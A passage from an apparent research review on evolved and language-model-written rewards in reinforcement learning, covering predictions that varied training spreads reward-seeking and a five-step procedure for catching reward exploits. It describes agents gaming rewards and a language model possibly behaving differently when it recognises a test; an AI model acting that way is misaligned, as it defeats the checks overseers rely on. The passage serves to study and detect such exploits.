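*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for which traits such training spreads. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. If 100,000 updates are divided equally among 100 environments, only 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works in one environment, but all 100,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. In *Physics of RL*, a related toy model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the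 training is varied enough.

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied a reward that an outer loop had evolved. DERL-full and EvoRS change the reward during training, which might make it more useful for a model to work out what currently earns reward. This is only a guess until someone runs the belief test on such a model.

### A checking procedure

The designer should plan these checks before the search starts, because the first one requires setting a measure aside.

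1. *Keep a second measure hidden from the search.* For a running humanoid, it could be the number of falls on rough ground. The designer records it for the winner of each round but doesn't use it for selection or show it to the language model. If fitness rises while the hidden measure gets worse, the search may have found an exploit. This check misses any fault that neither measure covers. It also stops being independent if the designer repeats the search until both measures look good.

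2. *Retrain with new seeds and with another learning algorithm.* New seeds show whether the winning agent was lucky, and another algorithm shows whether the reward suits only one learner. If a language model writes the rewards, the whole search needs repeating too. When Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on five rewards with five seeds each, differences between the rewards explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success on the larger key-and-door task. New seeds for one reward would therefore say little about the next search. Retraining misses exploits that every learner finds, and a poor result with another algorithm may be the fault of its settings.

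3. *Plot each reward term against fitness throughout training.* If a term rises while fitness stays flat, the agent may be collecting that reward without getting better at the task. A term much larger than the rest also deserves a closer look. The plots miss faults in the fitness itself, because reward and fitness can rise together while the behaviour gets worse. A term may also track fitness without having caused the improvement.

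4. *Change the environment.* The designer varies whatever stayed constant during the search, such as colours, positions, opponents or the length of an episode. The agent in this test should have the size and training time planned for actual use, because the failures that Pan and colleagues found often appeared only in larger networks. This check misses any feature that nobody thinks to vary. A language model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

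5. *Have people watch the agent.* The reviewers should include some who took no part in the search, and they should see whole episodes. Some episodes should be random picks and others the highest-scoring ones, since exploits tend to score well. Reviewers can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of episodes, 30 random episodes have a 74% chance of containing no example, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 300. Some faults are also invisible on video. Watching the simulated soccer players would probably not have revealed that their kicks would break a real robot's knees.
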